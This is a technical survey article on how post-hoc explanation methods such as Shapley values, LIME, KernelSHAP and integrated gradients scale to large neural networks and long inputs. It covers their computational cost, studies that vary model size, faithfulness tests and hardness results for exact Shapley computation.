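# Scaling Explanation Methods to Very Large Neural Networks and High-Dimensional Inputs

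## What post-hoc explanation methods do and what grows with size

Post-hoc explanation methods are procedures for working out what drove a trained machine-learning model's output without changing the model. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, contrast them with intrinsic methods, which rely on an architecture designed to be readable. Post-hoc explanations take many forms, including rules, influential training examples and counterfactuals (changed inputs that would have led to a different output). The most important form here is attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed to one output. A feature is whatever unit the user chooses to score, such as a pixel, an image patch, a word or a sentence.

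The best-known attribution methods date from 2016 and 2017. Their inventors tried them on short texts and on image classifiers with millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Language models now have billions of parameters and take whole documents as input. At that scale, the same methods become slow, or their output becomes noisy or unreadable. Small models had problems too. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, warn that explanations can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation.

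### Three words, eight outputs

Suppose a sentiment classifier receives the review "not bad overall" and returns 0.80, its probability that the review is positive. To find out what each word contributed, one can take words away and run the classifier again. Removing or replacing chosen features is masking, and each run of the model on one such input is a model call. Three words have eight subsets, counting the empty one and the whole review. Let the classifier return these (invented) outputs:

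| Words left in | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| not | 0.44 |
| bad | 0.14 |
| overall | 0.50 |
| not, bad | 0.74 |
| not, overall | 0.44 |
| bad, overall | 0.14 |
| not, bad, overall | 0.80 |

The table is a value function, which gives the model's output, $v(S)$, for each subset $S$ of features left in place. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. Here it turns the value function into one score per word. A word's score is the average change in the output when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words back one at a time.

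Three words can be added in six orders. In two of them, "bad" comes first and changes the output from 0.50 to 0.14, or −0.36. In one, it comes second, after "not", and changes the output from 0.44 to 0.74, or +0.30. In another, it comes second, after "overall", and the change is again −0.36. In the remaining two, it comes last and changes the output from 0.44 to 0.80, or +0.36. The six changes add up to −0.06, so their average, which is the Shapley value of "bad", is −0.01. The same calculation gives 0.29 for "not" and 0.02 for "overall". The three values add up to 0.30, the difference between the output with all three words and the output with none.

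For $n$ features the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before feature $i$. Shapley proved that no other rule has four properties at once. The scores add up to the total, interchangeable features score the same, a feature that never changes anything scores zero, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores.

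The −0.01 for "bad" is correct, even though the word strongly affects the output. "Bad" lowers the output on its own and raises it beside "not", and the two effects cancel in the average. This is an interaction, meaning that the combined effect of several features differs from the sum of their separate effects, and a list with one score per feature cannot show it.

The value function also involves an implicit choice of what replaces a masked word. Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish three common options in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*: a fixed reference value, an average over reference values drawn from data, and an average over values likely given the remaining features. The two averages match only when the features are statistically independent, which words and pixels are not.

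### LIME, KernelSHAP and gradients

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple surrogate to the model's behaviour near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate masked versions of the input, record the model's output on each, and choose the surrogate $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

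$f$ is the model, $z$ is a masked input, and $z'$ represents $z$ as a list with a one for each feature kept and a zero for each feature removed. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ gets further from the original input $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated surrogates. In practice, $g$ is a linear formula with at most $K$ non-zero coefficients, which are the attributions. For images, the features are super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels, and masking greys them out.

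A linear fit to the three-word review that weights all eight rows equally gives coefficients of 0.285, −0.015 and 0.015. It predicts 0.605 for the full review, while the classifier returned 0.80. LIME's weights would bring the fit closer to the classifier's output for the full review, but no sum of separate word effects can match all eight rows. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where a model is highly non-linear even close to the input.

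KernelSHAP is the same regression with a different weight. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that the fit returns the Shapley values exactly if it has no complexity penalty and the weight is

$$\pi(z') = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(n-|z'|)},$$

with $|z'|$ the number of features kept. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full input, which simply means that the surrogate has to match the model on those two. With three features each of the other six rows gets a weight of 1/3, and the regression gives 0.29, −0.01 and 0.02, the numbers from the hand calculation. With many features KernelSHAP uses a sample of the masks and gives an estimate.

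Gradient methods don't use masks. They compute the gradient, which is the list of partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$. Each one measures how fast the output changes when one input value changes slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of them in one forward and one backward pass, however many values the input has.

The weakness of plain gradients is flat ground. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only input there is gets no credit for the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ (a black image, say) to the input:

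$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example this gives 1, as it should, and in general the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues put the number at 20 to 300. Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023), in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, give a typical range of 200 to 1,000 and estimate that an explanation takes 50 to 1,000 times as long as a prediction. For text, the path runs through embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens (words or pieces of words) inside a language model.

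Integrated gradients and Shapley values measure different quantities. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it evenly. Integrated gradients also depend on the baseline. For $f = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that they split the credit evenly from a baseline of (0, 0) but assign all of it to $x_2$ from a baseline of (1, 0). Sarpong and Commey also cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two methods can therefore disagree about a large model for reasons other than its size.

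The families also differ in the access they need. LIME and KernelSHAP need only outputs, so anyone who can query a model can use them, provided that each query returns a number to explain. Gradients and integrated gradients need either the weights or a system that will run backpropagation on request, so they can't be used on a commercial model whose interface returns only outputs.

### When the input grows

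The number of feature subsets grows fastest. A model with $n$ features has $2^n$ subsets, so each added feature doubles the number. Twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets, and evaluating them all at a thousand model calls a second takes about seventeen minutes. A common type of image model divides a picture into 14 × 14 = 196 patches, which have about $10^{59}$ subsets. The words in a 1,000-word text have about $10^{301}$. Sarpong and Commey call exact Shapley values generally infeasible above 20 features. Some models, such as decision trees, have a structure that allows a shortcut, but whether neural networks do is a question for hardness proofs.

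Sampling avoids the full table by averaging over $M$ random orders. The estimate is unbiased and its variance falls as $1/M$, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. Each order requires $n$ calls because the features are restored one at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a 100 × 100 image, which needs 10,000 calls for a single order. Regression also needs many calls. Unless most coefficients are assumed to be zero, a linear surrogate with $n$ coefficients needs roughly $n$ different masked inputs for a unique fit. For a 224 × 224 image scored pixel by pixel, that is about 50,000 calls, and averaging out errors takes more.

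Masked inputs also become less natural as the number of features grows. In the three-word example, one subset in eight is the whole review and three more lack a single word. A random subset of an image's 196 patches keeps 98 on average, with a standard deviation of 7. Keeping nine tenths of the patches is more than eleven standard deviations above the mean and will practically never occur. Nearly every sample is missing about half its patches and looks unlike any photograph in the training data. LIME reduces this effect by also drawing the number of kept features at random, so perhaps one sample in ten is nearly complete. KernelSHAP gives more weight to nearly complete inputs, but it gives the same extra weight to nearly empty ones.

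A model's behaviour on such inputs may reveal little about how it handled the real one. Sundararajan and colleagues offered this as speculation about artefacts in Shapley-style scores, and it has since become a standing dispute, which Sarpong and Commey describe. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that independent masking tests the model on inputs that never occur in real data, and that strongly correlated features then get implausibly large scores. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum defend independent masking because filling the gaps with likely values confuses the features the model uses with those that are merely correlated with them. Both objections seem sound. Filling the gaps with likely values also takes a lot of computation, because it requires estimates for all $2^n$ patterns of gaps. Some fixes take less computation, such as training the model further on masked inputs.

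Even if every score could be computed exactly and without effort, a 224 × 224 image would produce 50,176 pixel scores, and a long report might produce 10,000 token scores. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that no user can be expected to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if the user can inspect every weight. Viewers can partly summarise the scores for an image by eye, because neighbouring pixels merge into regions, but they can't do this with text. Scores are also harder to estimate when they are spread over many features. If 10,000 tokens share a change in output of 0.3, the average score is 0.00003, and the sampling error can easily be larger than that when the estimate uses a practical amount of computation.

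The obvious solution is to score fewer, larger features. LIME does this with super-pixels, and Ribeiro and colleagues showed only ten of them in their example with Inception, Google's image classifier. Grouping shrinks the table of subsets and leaves the reader fewer scores to interpret. It also discards whatever happens inside a group, and some behaviour doesn't fit any grouping. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which the presence or absence of super-pixels cannot explain.

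### When the model grows

A larger model leaves the number of subsets as it was and raises the price of each call. During a forward pass a network multiplies each weight by an input value and adds the result to a running sum, and it does so for every token. That makes two operations per weight per token, so for a model with $P$ parameters and a text of $T$ tokens

$$\text{cost of one call} \approx 2 \times P \times T.$$

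*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) popularised this estimate, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still uses it as the standard count. If a model routes each token through only some of its weights, $P$ counts only those. The formula omits the computation for attention, through which tokens exchange information, and this computation per token grows with the length of the text. By the 2020 paper's count, it stays relatively small while the text is much shorter than twelve times the model's width, the number of values that represent each token between layers. For a width of 8,192, attention takes as much computation as the formula counts when the text reaches about 98,000 tokens.

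For a model with 70 billion parameters and a text of 1,000 tokens, one call requires $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations, which takes about a third of a second on hardware that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. Explaining one output with a regression on 5,000 masked inputs then takes about half an hour. With 7 billion parameters, it takes three minutes. Slow explanations predate language models. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest's prediction from 5,000 samples, but around ten minutes to explain one by Inception.

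Gradients seem to take little compute by comparison. In training, the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open language model for code, attributes this to computing gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer. An explanation needs only the input gradients, so with suitable software each step of integrated gradients takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Three hundred steps on the 70-billion-parameter model would take three and a half minutes.

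Backpropagation needs more memory than an ordinary forward pass. A forward pass can discard a layer's intermediate values (its activations) as soon as the next layer has used them, but backpropagation uses them again in the backward pass. In a network with 80 layers of width 8,192, storing one activation vector per token per layer for a 1,000-token text takes 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and a real network keeps several such vectors. Software can recompute activations instead of storing them, which saves memory but takes more time.

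Gradients can also fluctuate widely when an image changes by an amount too small to see. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) showed this in *SmoothGrad* by gradually shifting an image and tracking the derivative for one pixel, while the classifier's label stayed correct throughout. A map of such derivatives looks like scattered specks. To reduce them, they averaged the maps from about 50 noisy copies of the image, which takes about 50 times as much computation. They had no ground truth, so they judged the results by eye. They also left open the possibility that the specks are accurate and that scattered pixels really do matter to the network.

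Depth is one possible cause. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that in plain networks the correlation between gradients at two typical inputs falls as $1/2^L$ with the number of layers $L$. At 24 layers the correlation is about one in 17 million, so the gradients are practically white noise. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, slow the decline to roughly $1/\sqrt{L}$ when the network also rescales its activations suitably. Nearly all large networks now have skip connections, so the slower rate describes them better. It is still only a loose guide, because the proofs cover fully connected networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken as training proceeds.

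Networks with skip connections still produce noisy gradient maps. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows a noisy map from a normally trained ResNet50, an image classifier with skip connections, and sparse maps from versions whose training included deliberately disturbed images, so training matters as well as architecture. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) links the noise to how sharply the network's function varies, which would make it a real property of the model that smoothing would remove. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which attributes the outputs of language models to tokens, also criticizes plain gradient maps as noisy and poor at locating the relevant features. But ResNet50 has only about 25 million parameters, so large models share this problem with smaller ones, and there is little evidence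 that parameter count alone makes it worse.

Long texts combine both kinds of growth, because each extra token adds a feature to score and increases the computation in every call. If masking replaces tokens without shortening the text, one random order takes $n$ calls of $2Pn$ operations each, or $2Pn^2$ in total. On the 70-billion-parameter model, a single order takes six minutes for 1,000 tokens and nearly ten hours for 10,000, excluding attention.

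A remedy usually reduces either the number of model calls or the time each call takes, so the choice depends on which is the bottleneck. Grouping words into sentences, or assuming that only a few features and interactions matter, reduces the number of calls but doesn't make each one faster. Faster hardware, or a small surrogate in place of the model, shortens each call, but 196 patches still have $10^{59}$ subsets. A learned explainer, a second network that outputs the attributions in one pass, moves most of the calls into its own training, so it saves time only for someone who wants a great many explanations of the same model.

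## LIME on language models of increasing size

Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, tested whether LIME's explanations get better or worse as a language model grows. They used versions of Microsoft's DeBERTaV3 language model with 22, 44, 86 and 304 million parameters. The larger models were more accurate, but LIME's highlighted words matched the words people had marked no better than they did for the smaller models. Heyen and colleagues concluded that LIME's explanations are partly out of line with the models' internal decision process, but their data don't fully support that conclusion.

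### Four models, three datasets

Two of the datasets, MNLI and e-SNLI, test natural language inference, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The third, CoS-e, consists of commonsense questions, such as where to get a new saw, each with five candidate answers. The models had no training on CoS-e. In e-SNLI and CoS-e, people have marked the words that justify the correct answer.

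For each model, Heyen and colleagues explained 100 test examples per dataset. They always explained the answer the model gave, even when it was wrong. They do not report how many masked inputs LIME used per explanation. Too few would make the word rankings noisy and could hide a trend.

They scored agreement with people as intersection over union: the number of words that both LIME and the annotators chose, divided by the number that either chose. LIME's share of the words was fixed at the annotators' average, 19% of the text in e-SNLI and 26% in CoS-e. The other measure, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the model's probability for its answer $c$ after the top-ranked words are removed from the text $x$:

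$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(c \mid x) - p(c \mid x \text{ without the top words}).$$

They computed this for the top 10%, 30% and 50% of words and combined the three results. Their text describes an average but their formula shows a sum, so the scale is unclear, though this doesn't affect comparisons between models.

| Dataset | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Agreement with people |
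|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 22 | 87.8% | 0.785 | no marked words |
| MNLI | 44 | 87.8% | 0.817 | no marked words |
| MNLI | 86 | 90.0% | 0.796 | no marked words |
| MNLI | 304 | 90.2% | 0.823 | no marked words |
| e-SNLI | 22 | 92.0% | 0.726 | 0.282 |
| e-SNLI | 44 | 92.2% | 0.724 | 0.259 |
| e-SNLI | 86 | 93.1% | 0.764 | 0.254 |
| e-SNLI | 304 | 93.2% | 0.778 | 0.256 |
| CoS-e | 22 | 33.1% | 0.304 | 0.233 |
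| CoS-e | 44 | 33.6% | 0.316 | 0.231 |
| CoS-e | 86 | 35.9% | 0.356 | 0.235 |
| CoS-e | 304 | 37.8% | 0.391 | 0.230 |

The largest model has the highest comprehensiveness on every dataset, but the estimates are noisy because they come from only 100 examples. If we treat the samples as independent, the gap between the smallest and largest models is about one standard error on MNLI, one and a half on e-SNLI and three on CoS-e, so only the CoS-e increase is clear. Agreement with people shows no change beyond the noise, although a sample this small could miss a real change of about 0.03.

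Agreement is also low in absolute terms. A score of 0.256 on e-SNLI means that people had marked roughly four in ten of the words LIME selected. Random selections of the same size would score about 0.10 on e-SNLI and 0.15 on CoS-e, so LIME does better than chance on both, by a wider margin on e-SNLI.

Computing time limited the sample size. On one Nvidia T4 chip, generating the 100 CoS-e explanations took 35 minutes for the smallest model and over four and a half hours for the largest.

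### Disagreement with people

Agreement with people measures whether an explanation looks right to a person (plausibility), not whether it reflects what the model does (faithfulness). In one MNLI pair, one speaker says that something worked all through college and the other says that it "never worked". If a model has learned that "never" usually signals a contradiction and ignores the rest, a faithful explanation would highlight only "never". It would score lower on agreement with people than an unfaithful explanation that highlighted both "never" and "worked".

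Heyen and colleagues reason that a more accurate model should rely on more of the words that people rely on, so if LIME's highlights don't become more like the human ones, the highlights must be wrong. But accuracy on e-SNLI rose by only 1.2 percentage points, which gives little reason to expect any change. On CoS-e, even the largest model got 62% of the questions wrong. For those questions, LIME was explaining a wrong answer while the annotators had marked the words that support the right one, so a faithful explanation could well disagree with them.

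In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured the correlation between attributions' agreement with human-marked words and their faithfulness scores for three language models on e-SNLI. The attributions came from attention weights and gradients, not LIME. The correlation had an absolute value below 0.04 for every model. With about 400 examples per model, they would probably have detected a correlation of 0.14 or more. Unchanged agreement with people is therefore very weak evidence about whether LIME became less faithful.

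### Removing words and scrambling weights

Comprehensiveness is a form of deletion test. A full deletion test removes features in order of importance and tracks the output, and a steep early fall counts in the explanation's favour. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input and restores features in the same order, so a steep early rise counts in its favour. Both tests use the model's behaviour on damaged inputs as evidence about its behaviour on the intact input.

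Heyen and colleagues noticed in their results that removing words from two unrelated sentences usually leaves them unrelated, so a neutral prediction may barely change even when LIME has found the right words. For the largest model on MNLI, neutral pairs scored 0.789 and contradictory pairs 0.939. The score for contradictory pairs rose steadily with model size on MNLI, starting at 0.810, but not on e-SNLI.

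A more confident model can also score higher even if its explanations are no better, because a probability of 0.95 can fall further than one of 0.60. This may account for part of the rise on CoS-e, where Heyen and colleagues don't report confidence.

They also had no random baseline, which matters because removing half the words from a sentence damages it whichever words are removed. In 120 tests on step-by-step reasoning by ten frontier models, Basu and Chakraborty compared raw comprehensiveness with a test of whether the chosen steps beat random ones. The two gave different verdicts in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those the raw score was favourable but the comparison with random steps was not.

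The main test keeps the top 20% of words, deletes or replaces the rest, and measures how much of the prediction remains. It compares this with the result for 50 random selections. Whether the other words are deleted or replaced can change which explanation method scores better. For a Llama-3.2 model on e-SNLI, words chosen by attention beat 86.4% of random selections when the other words were deleted, but only 42.6% when they were replaced with words from other examples. Words chosen by gradients beat about 83% in both cases. In 18 of 56 English deletion tests, the explanations did worse than random ones.

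*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares deletion scores with how much each attribution method helped people understand an image classifier, and finds that the scores poorly predict usefulness. A faithful explanation can still be too complicated to help anyone.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check in 2018 that doesn't require removing features. It replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and computes the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot depend on what the network learned. A companion check retrains the network on shuffled labels. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that many gradient-based techniques were insensitive to such changes. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can depend on the weights and still rank the features wrongly.

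### Standard training as the cause

Julius Adebayo later made a broader claim in a 2023 talk, *Confronting the Faithfulness Challenge with Post-hoc Model Explanations*. Adebayo defined an explanation as faithful if a feature's score indicates how much the output changes when that feature is removed, and argued that consistent evidence shows explanations of large networks trained in the standard way are unfaithful by this definition.

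*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026; last author Adebayo) gives the reasoning. Standard training rewards a model only for correct predictions. It doesn't teach the model what a missing word means, so the model has to extrapolate when words are masked. It also doesn't make the model's output roughly linear around each input, so a gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change, may not predict the effect of removing a word. Even a faithful explanation may be specific to one training run, since two models with the same accuracy can give contradictory attributions for the same input.

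This argument does not depend on parameter count. It is as much a reason to doubt explanations of the 22-million-parameter DeBERTaV3 model as explanations of the largest one, and it gives no reason to expect a particular trend as the models grow.

Removal tests can work, however, if the model has learned to handle missing words. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar in size to DeBERTaV3, on 16 classification datasets. In half of each training batch, they masked a random share of the words, from none to all. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall, and a statistical test generally no longer flagged masked inputs as out-of-distribution for the model.

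They then masked the words ranked most important, a step at a time, recomputing the ranking after each step, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from random masking. The area between the two curves is the score, and a negative score is worse than random. On SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences, the results spread widely:

| Attribution method | Score on SST2 |
|---|---|
| Gradient multiplied by input, with sign | −3.7 |
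| Plain gradient (size only) | 12.2 |
| Integrated gradients (size only) | 13.7 |
| Integrated gradients, with sign | 31.8 |
| Masking one word at a time, with sign | 51.6 |
| Search for the most damaging order of masking | 56.4 |

Some of this spread comes from the design of the test. The search in the last row optimises the quantity that the test measures, and methods that keep the sign can push the model towards the opposite label, which lowers accuracy further. But neither effect explains why plain gradients did better than gradients multiplied by the input, since only the latter keep the sign. The test does separate better methods from worse ones. On bAbI-2, a synthetic question-answering dataset, the same methods all beat random masking and scored much closer together, between 19.7 and 41.1.

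This answers Adebayo's claim only for models with the special fine-tuning. In a sense it also supports the diagnosis, because Madsen, Ismail and colleagues cite masked fine-tuning as an example of the right kind of remedy. Andreas Madsen is an author of both papers. A company that already runs a model without this fine-tuning can either fine-tune the model and deploy the new version, or test the old version on inputs it never learned to handle, as Heyen and colleagues did.

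### Definitions before methods

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that such disputes are a symptom of researchers inventing explanation methods without first defining what an explanation should achieve and for whom. Using a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, they found that 77% proposed a new method but only 11% formally defined the goal. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but different tests measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another. In LIME, one of their examples, the user must choose how large a neighbourhood around the input to sample, but nobody has specified what aspect of the explanation that choice should control.

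They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of these methods. Of these, 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, yet 76% said the methods had helped at least moderately. The sample is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond.

One could object that deep learning itself advanced through trial and error, with theory following later. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see predictions improve, while explanation research has no such signal of progress. That seems too strong as a general statement, because masked fine-tuning provides a usable signal for one narrow definition of faithfulness. But this signal appeared only after Madsen, Reddy and Chandar had settled on a definition and changed the model to suit it, which fits Moshkovitz and colleagues' argument better.

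### Later studies that vary model size

For image classifiers too, explanations do not consistently agree better with people as models get larger. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared 11 image classifiers with 7 to 303 million parameters. It applied five attribution methods, not including LIME, and measured how well the highlighted pixels matched regions marked by people. The largest model did significantly better in 11 of 90 comparisons across sizes within a model family. In another 31 there was a significant difference, but a smaller model matched or beat the largest, and in 48 there was no significant difference. Most effects were small or negligible.

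On the chest X-rays, the classifiers detected a collapsed lung fairly well, yet only about 1% to 3% of the top-ranked pixels fell inside the marked areas. Those areas cover 1.4% of an average image, so a random ranking would do about as well. The networks may have used cues elsewhere in the image, or the maps may have been wrong, and we can't tell which from the agreement score.

Cedro and Chlebus also ran a version of the randomisation check that scrambled ten layers at a time. It showed no consistent trend with size either. Explanations generally changed more for the larger convolutional networks than for the smaller ones, but among vision transformers they usually changed more for the smaller model.

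*Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) compares the words that LIME and SHAP rank highest in Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The overlap between the smaller models and the largest was consistently low, and repeated runs gave nearly the same result, so sampling noise is an unlikely cause. Explaining a small model to save time and applying the result to a larger one in the same family may therefore mislead. But the comparison doesn't show which model's explanations are more faithful, so Heyen and colleagues' question remains open for models this large.

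Explanations that language models write about their own answers tend to improve with size. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, inserted words into the inputs of 75 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and checked whether the explanations mentioned the words that changed the answer. Larger models did better on every measure. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that faithfulness rises by 11.9 percentage points with each doubling in size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds a steady rise across six Qwen 3 models but no clear trend among proprietary ones, and suggests that size matters little beyond a modest level of ability. A larger model may be better at describing its own behaviour, but these results don't carry over to LIME, which fits the same kind of linear formula to a model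 of any size.

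## What can be computed exactly, and explanations that come with a proof

Computing Shapley values exactly would at least remove the sampling noise from explanations. Software can do this quickly for decision trees, but no fast general method exists for neural networks unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. A narrower kind of explanation identifies a set of pixels that guarantees the prediction. It comes with a proof, but so far only for networks thousands of times smaller than large language models.

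### An average that counts

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. There is no known fast method for some problems that ask whether a solution exists, such as whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The class #P (read "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many equal splits there are. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because the count shows whether there are any.

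SHAP is the usual name for Shapley values that explain a model's output. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) proves that when the features are independent, computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's expected output, which is its average over random inputs. The easy direction of the proof is getting the expected output from the SHAP values. They add up to the model's output for the input being explained minus the expected output, so subtracting their sum from that output gives the expected output.

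The other direction is more surprising, because a single average seems to contain much less information than $2^n$ subsets. Take one feature to score and $n$ others, each either 0 or 1. Fix the scored feature at one of its values, and let $v_k$ be the sum, over all subsets of $k$ other features, of the expected output with those $k$ features held at their actual values. The Shapley formula gives subsets of the same size the same weight, so it needs only these $n+1$ sums, once for each value of the scored feature. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that for any positive number $z$,

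$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} v_k\, z^k = (1+z)^n\, E_z,$$

where $E_z$ is the expected output after raising each feature's probability $p_j$ of taking its actual value to $(p_j+z)/(1+z)$. Computing $E_z$ for $n+1$ different values of $z$ gives $n+1$ linear equations, which determine all the sums. The number of subsets is therefore no obstacle for a model whose expected output is easy to compute, such as a linear regression or a decision tree.

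Logistic regression is not such a model, although it is only a single neuron. It adds up weighted features and passes the total $t$ through the S-shaped curve $1/(1+e^{-t})$. The proof turns number splitting into a question about the average output of this neuron. For example, there are two ways to select half the total of the numbers 1, 2 and 3, either 3 alone or 1 and 2 together. A logistic regression with one on-off feature per number, weights of 10, 20 and 30, and a constant of −35 outputs close to 1 when the selected numbers add up to more than 3, and close to 0 otherwise. Three of the eight possible selections add up to more than 3, so the average output is about 3/8.

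In general, an unequal split has one side above half the total and one side below it, while in an equal split neither side is above. If $C$ of the $2^n$ selections are exactly half, the average output is therefore very close to

$$\frac{2^n - C}{2^{n+1}}.$$

Setting this to 3/8 with $n=3$ gives $C=2$. Any fast method for computing the average exactly could therefore also count equal splits quickly, and counting them is #P-hard. Networks of sigmoid neurons (neurons with this S-shaped curve) include the one-neuron case, so computing the average for them is at least as hard.

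### Which values are tractable

How hard SHAP values are to compute also depends on what replaces a missing feature. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares the three options that Sarpong and Commey distinguish: a fixed reference value (baseline SHAP), values drawn from the data (interventional SHAP, which KernelSHAP typically computes) and values likely given the remaining features (conditional SHAP). In the table, "fast" means polynomial time and "hard" means at least NP-hard, so a fast method for a hard case would imply P = NP.

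| Model | Interventional | Conditional, dependent features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | fast | hard |
| Single decision tree | fast | hard |
| Sum or average of trees | fast | hard |
| Majority vote of trees | hard | hard |
| Logistic regression | hard | hard |
| Network of sigmoid neurons | hard | hard |

The two kinds of tree ensemble differ because the Shapley values of a sum of models are the sums of the models' Shapley values. If an ensemble adds its trees' outputs, a program can score each tree separately and add the results. This doesn't work for a majority vote, which is not a sum. Computing exact Shapley values remains hard for neural networks even with a fixed reference value, the simplest of the three options.

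The last column is relevant to the dispute over unnatural masked inputs, because filling the gaps with likely values makes exact computation hard even for models where it is otherwise easy. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved this for a model that only outputs one of its features, so all the difficulty comes from the dependence between features.

These are worst-case results about exact values. They don't imply that every network is hard to explain, or that good estimates are impossible to get. With 50 numbers to split, two additional equal splits change the average output by only about $10^{-15}$, so the proof relies on extreme precision. But running the model on 10,000 random inputs will usually give the average to within 0.01. Sampling also works for Shapley values, although long texts need much smaller errors. Vidal and Ferry similarly point out that many NP-hard problems are solvable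 in practice. They report that the best solvers for one common type, mixed-integer linear programs, have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, thanks to better algorithms and hardware.

### Exact scores that don't answer the question

Even an exact score may not tell users what they want to know. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attribution methods that are complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is complete if its scores add up to the total change in output, and linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' scores. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, which neural networks easily satisfy.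 The result covers common uses of attribution, including describing the model's behaviour near an input, finding features it relies on spuriously, and advising people how to change a decision.

A case with one feature shows how this can happen. Let $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$. Both functions equal 0 at the reference point $x=0$ and 1 at the actual input $x=1$, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But increasing $x$ to 1.01 raises $f$ to 1.01 and lowers $g$ to about 0.99. If $x$ were a loan applicant's income and the output a credit rating, the applicant could not tell from the score whether earning more would help. The same can happen with many features. If a model adds $f(x)$ to a function of the other features, replacing $f$ with $g$ leaves every integrated-gradients score unchanged, and every Shapley value too if the reference value is fixed.

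The theorem shows only that such scores can fail. Someone who knows that a model is nearly linear can rule out $g$, which makes the score informative again. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that lack one of the two properties. Plain gradients, for example, are not complete, and they would distinguish $f$ (slope 1) from $g$ (slope −1). However, methods outside the theorem's scope are not necessarily useful.

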